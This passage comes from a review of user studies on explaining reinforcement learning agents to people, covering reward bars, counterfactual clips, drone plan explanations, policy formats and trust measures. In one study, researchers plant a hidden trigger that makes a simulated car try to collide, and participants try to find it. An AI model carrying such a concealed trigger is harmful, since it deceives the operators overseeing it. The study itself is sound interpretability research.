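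In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars. They trained four cars to drive on a simulated highway with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and three Ms. Pac-Man agents that favoured ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts. After exclusions, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159. Participants saw either decisive or randomly chosen moments, with or without bars. Those shown bars saw a still image of each moment instead of a clip, because the bars change from one moment to the next.

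For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent put first, or that it was indifferent. Reward bars significantly improved their answers in both studies. Decisive moments were better than random ones only for Pac-Man, and only without bars. Septon and colleagues also report two comparisons in which the agent's preference was slight:

| Display | Fast car: speed over changing lanes | Ghost hunter: ghosts over pills |
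|---|---:|---:|
| Clips of random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Clips of decisive moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Decisive moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

They take this as a sign that the combination can help when preferences are close. However, guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did no better than chance at recognising the ghost hunter with any display. For the fast car, the 95% confidence intervals for the two displays with bars overlap (41–69% and 34–54%).

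Reward bars also had an advantage in this task. The researchers decided what each Pac-Man agent preferred by watching it play and looking at its Q-values, which the bars also show. Participants with bars could therefore see some of the information used to set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well.

The bars had two limitations that the task could not reveal. The researchers trained the agents with HRA, so the bars show what determined each choice but can show more reward than a car could earn in any single drive. The highway cars also had no bar for collisions, although they lost 3 points for a crash. The study therefore shows that people can use bars to rank three desirable objectives, but it leaves open whether they can use them to judge how much safety a car gives up for speed.

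### Clips of the action not taken

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their program, COViz, makes each clip in four steps:

1. It runs the agent in a simulator and saves the simulator's state before each action.
2. It forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps. In the studies, the alternative course was seven steps long.
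3. It restores the saved state and lets the agent take the action it preferred.
4. It draws both courses in the same video. The real car is green, and a red rectangle moves away from it to show where the car would have gone.

To choose which moments to show, COViz compares the ends of the two courses:

$$I(s_i)=\big|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\big|$$

V is the total reward the agent expects from a state onwards, k is the number of steps, and p and q are the preferred and alternative courses. The team first tried an importance score based on Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS, but it tended to select moments when the car immediately undid the forced action, so the two courses looked almost identical. The same problem arises when the delivery robot turns round after one step into the office corridor. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions in future.

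They tested COViz on three highway cars with the same reward settings as three of Septon and colleagues' four. Participants saw four moments for each car and then judged which of two rewards it cared about more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of display. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each car. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Display | Study 1 | Study 2 |
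|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | – |
| COViz clips | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz clips and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies. This is stronger evidence for combining displays than Anderson and colleagues had, because the researchers compared the combination directly with each part and replicated the result. Practice may have helped in the second study, which always showed the combination last, but the first study did not use that order. The researchers describe clips alone and bars alone as better than guessing. That can be true only if participants had more than two possible answers, since guessing between two would be right 50% of the time, above the 42% and 45% reported.

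A plausible reason for the gain is that each display shows information the other lacks. The bars show that the car expects more reward for changing lanes, but not what it will do on the road. The clip might show the green car moving right while the red one stays behind a lorry, but a viewer cannot tell from it whether the green car moved for the sake of the lane change, the free road or the right-hand lane.

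However, of the 49 participants who had used all three displays, 28 ranked the COViz clips first and 26 ranked the combination last.

### Choosing between two imperfect drones

In *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) set people a task closer to an operator's. In their system, COGLE, simulated drones deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. The risks depend on the terrain, how the drone flies and the mission's goals. Two imperfect drones each plan a flight, and the user has to pick the better drone for the mission.

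COGLE explains the plans in three ways. A "What" narrative compares what the two drones do. A "Why" narrative attributes the better plan to the drone's skills, which the researchers measured in experiments with altered situations. A "Where" picture marks risks on the map, including obstacles the user may have overlooked. For the invented delivery drone, the "What" might be that it keeps further from the buildings than its rival, the "Why" that it is better at judging the width of a gap, and the "Where" a map with the gap marked in red. Saulières groups COGLE with methods that compare an agent's course of action with an alternative, in this case by the types of risk.

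In the user study, participants picked a drone and then saw the explanation. The researchers wanted to know whether the explanations would teach people to pick the better drone by themselves. The explanations had only a small effect, and participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues attribute this to the task and the timing of the explanations. Many factors decide whether a mission succeeds, and even ten factors with two possible values each make 1,024 kinds of mission. A person who has learned why one drone did better on a ridge with a low approach may therefore have learned little about the next mission. They think explanations would be more useful before the decision, when the user can apply them to the mission at hand.

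Other experiments fit this account. Anderson and colleagues' participants also made each prediction before seeing the explanation, and did not improve over 14 decisions. Participants who judged the delivery robot's routes or the highway cars' preferences could consult the explanation while they answered, and they benefited. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish that timing made the difference. A direct test would give the same COGLE explanations to one group before each choice and to another afterwards.

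In such a test, an explanation given before the decision may help the user compare the two plans, or it may only reveal which plan the system recommends. A user who always follows the recommendation will seem well informed as long as the system is right, so the test would have to include missions in which the system recommends the worse drone.

### The same rules as text, a tree or a program

A person who finds an explanation unhelpful may be struggling with its content or its format. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, kept the content constant and varied the format. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway according to a small decision tree, which reaches an action after at most three tests. The tree is the policy itself, so the explanation is completely faithful. Each of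 the 231 participants, recruited online, received the policy in one of four formats: the tree, plain text written from a template, simplified and indented text, or a program of if-else statements.

Participants watched four eight-second videos and chose the car's next actions from five options, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers combined the two into a score:

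$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c^{\text{after}}_i\,\delta^{\text{after}}_i-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c^{\text{before}}_i\,\delta^{\text{before}}_i$$

Here δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. If someone was wrong with confidence 0.6 before the explanation and right with confidence 0.8 after it, that question adds 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. Confident mistakes after the explanation lower the score.

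People with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the plain text. Compared with people who had the simplified text, those with the tree had combined scores 2.5 points higher, and those with the program had combined scores 1.4 points higher.

Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, even though the program had produced a better score than the simplified text. They also found the program harder to use than any other version. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

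The more experience participants had with computer science, the worse the text did relative to the tree and the program, both in people's scores and in several of their ratings. Only 46 participants reported any such experience. Before the task, each participant watched a one-minute video in which the car either crashed or reached a finish line. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the system afterwards but predicted the car's actions just as well.

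Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, found the opposite preference. Their system, PolicyExplainer, fits a decision tree to an agent's policy and draws the tree's rules as a diagram. The tree matches at least 99% of the agent's actions. In the diagram, each relevant feature of the situation has a horizontal line, and a coloured band crosses the lines at the values that lead to an action. For "why not?" questions, the system finds the most similar situation in which the agent would take the other action and draws both rules, so the reader can see where the bands differ.

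Ten graduate students in computer science compared these diagrams with text from an earlier system, using an agent that drives a taxi on a small grid. They looked at nine explanations in each format, told the researcher when they thought they had understood each one, and later rated the two systems. All ten preferred the diagrams. Participants also rated the diagrams as easier to understand and better for building trust. The team had planned to compare how quickly people understood the two formats, but several participants gave up on the text because it was so long.

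The two results are compatible. The text in Mishra and colleagues' study listed every condition under which the agent would take an action, while PolicyExplainer's answer to "when?" questions showed only the three most common sets of conditions. Participants could also consult other panels in PolicyExplainer, including one that played out the taxi's route. They were comparing a short, interactive explanation with a long, static one, so their preference is weak evidence about pictures and text in general. They also never had to predict what the taxi would do, so the study did not test whether those who thought they had understood were right.

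The team also showed PolicyExplainer to three HIV researchers, using an agent that recommends drug combinations. A team member operated the interface while the researchers decided what to look at. The researchers found it easy to understand, and two said the questions and answers made them think about alternatives. Such interviews help improve a design, but they do not test whether a doctor would catch a bad recommendation.

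### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies test whether people can use an explanation to do something, as Gyevnar and Towers urged. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw part of an agent's path and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with the paper's method than with two other kinds of generated text or with no explanation. The researchers found no significant difference between their explanations and ones written by human experts, although this does not prove that the two are equally good. Participants knew nothing about the agent's pattern of behaviour beforehand, so a sentence stating it would have given them most of the answer.

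*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) deals with teams of agents that each act on their own information. Participants used a map of a search-and-rescue scenario with four agents and four tasks to predict whether and when particular tasks would happen. They did better with the new explanations than with an older method. The researchers think this is because the new explanations separate what is certain from what is uncertain, while the older method describes each agent alone and can leave out how it depends on the others.

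*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people choose which clips of an agent to watch. Users fill in drop-down menus to request, for instance, clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. A program translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded behaviour for matches. In a first study, 40 members of the public matched requests to videos or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of their answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

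The second study is one of the few to test debugging. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find this trigger, eight using ASQ-IT and five watching a fixed list of HIGHLIGHTS clips.

After seeing the same two example videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users and two of the eight ASQ-IT users had the correct trigger among their guesses. After using their systems, one HIGHLIGHTS user and four ASQ-IT users gave the correct answer. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users had replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one, and several complained that they could not find the clips they needed to test their ideas. With thirteen people, the difference in final answers could easily be due to chance. But the lack of suitable clips is a convincing explanation, because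 someone who suspects that lane 2 is the trigger needs to see what the car does in lane 3, and a fixed selection of clips may never show that.

### What the answers measure

Someone who correctly predicts an agent's next action has a good idea of how it behaves, at least in situations like those in the test, but may still be wrong about why it chose that action. Similarly, a set of rules can match every recorded flight and still include the wrong reason for the drone's detour.

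Asking people which objective matters more in an agent's choice is ambiguous. The delivery drone's tallest bar for the detour is progress, but it chose the detour over the gap because of the difference in collisions. Test designers have to specify which of these objectives counts as the right answer. Even a correct ranking would not show an operator how much extra risk the drone would accept to save a minute.

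Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people look for the causes of an agent's failures. The researchers expected explanations to help people find these causes and to raise their trust in the agent. But if an explanation reveals a serious fault, trust should fall. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study that measures understanding and trust separately. In one task, participants work out an Atari agent's action from a readable version of its policy. In another, they watch clips of the original agent and the readable version and rate how much they trust each one's decisions. The second task shows whether the readable version plays as convincingly as the original, not whether people understand it.

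Satisfaction has been a poor guide to performance. In the first COViz study, people who saw only ordinary clips were the least accurate (31%) but gave the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7). The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant, but accuracy did differ significantly between the combination and the other displays. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, reward bars improved people's answers but did not change their satisfaction or confidence. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants gave a higher usefulness rating to the version that helped them less.

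This is not very surprising, because people who aren't told whether their answers were right can only judge how easy the explanation was to follow, and a smooth paragraph is easier to follow than a branching diagram. The text may also give them a false sense of having understood. Septon and colleagues suggest that future systems should give users feedback on how well they understand the agent.

Ratings still matter because people have to be willing to use an explanation. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants ignored the text and relied on a first impression of the video, and several of Mishra and colleagues' participants gave up on explanations they found too long. An operator who dislikes the combination of clips and bars may switch one of them off and lose the benefit that the COViz studies measured.

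### From games to operators

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers who had first seen the agent less than an hour earlier. An operator may supervise the same drone for months and could learn to read a display that confuses a beginner. Tambwekar and Gombolay mention this as a limitation, and add that people who watch a cartoon car may not feel what a crash would mean. But Anderson and colleagues' participants had eight minutes for most decisions and still ran out of time with two displays, while a drone operator may have only seconds.

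The agents were also unusually easy to explain. The highway cars had three rewards with everyday names and were designed to have different preferences. The highway studies used a handful of such cars, so it is uncertain whether bars and clips would work as well for a drone whose preferences differ only slightly from what its operator wants. COGLE had more factors to weigh, and its explanations achieved little, though that may have been because of their timing.

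Bad decisions are probably much rarer in real use than in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, where half of the delivery robot's routes came from the wrong priorities. With explanations, a typical participant recognised 75% of these bad routes and wrongly rejected 11% of the good ones. Suppose an operator judges equally well, but only 1 route in 100 is bad. Out of 10,000 routes, the operator would reject 75 of the 100 bad ones and 1,089 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 6% of the rejections would be justified. Without explanations, the operator would reject 44 bad routes and 3,168 good ones, and only about 1% of the rejections would be justified. The explanations would still be a clear improvement, but an operator whose rejections were wrong 15 times out of 16 might soon stop rejecting routes at all.
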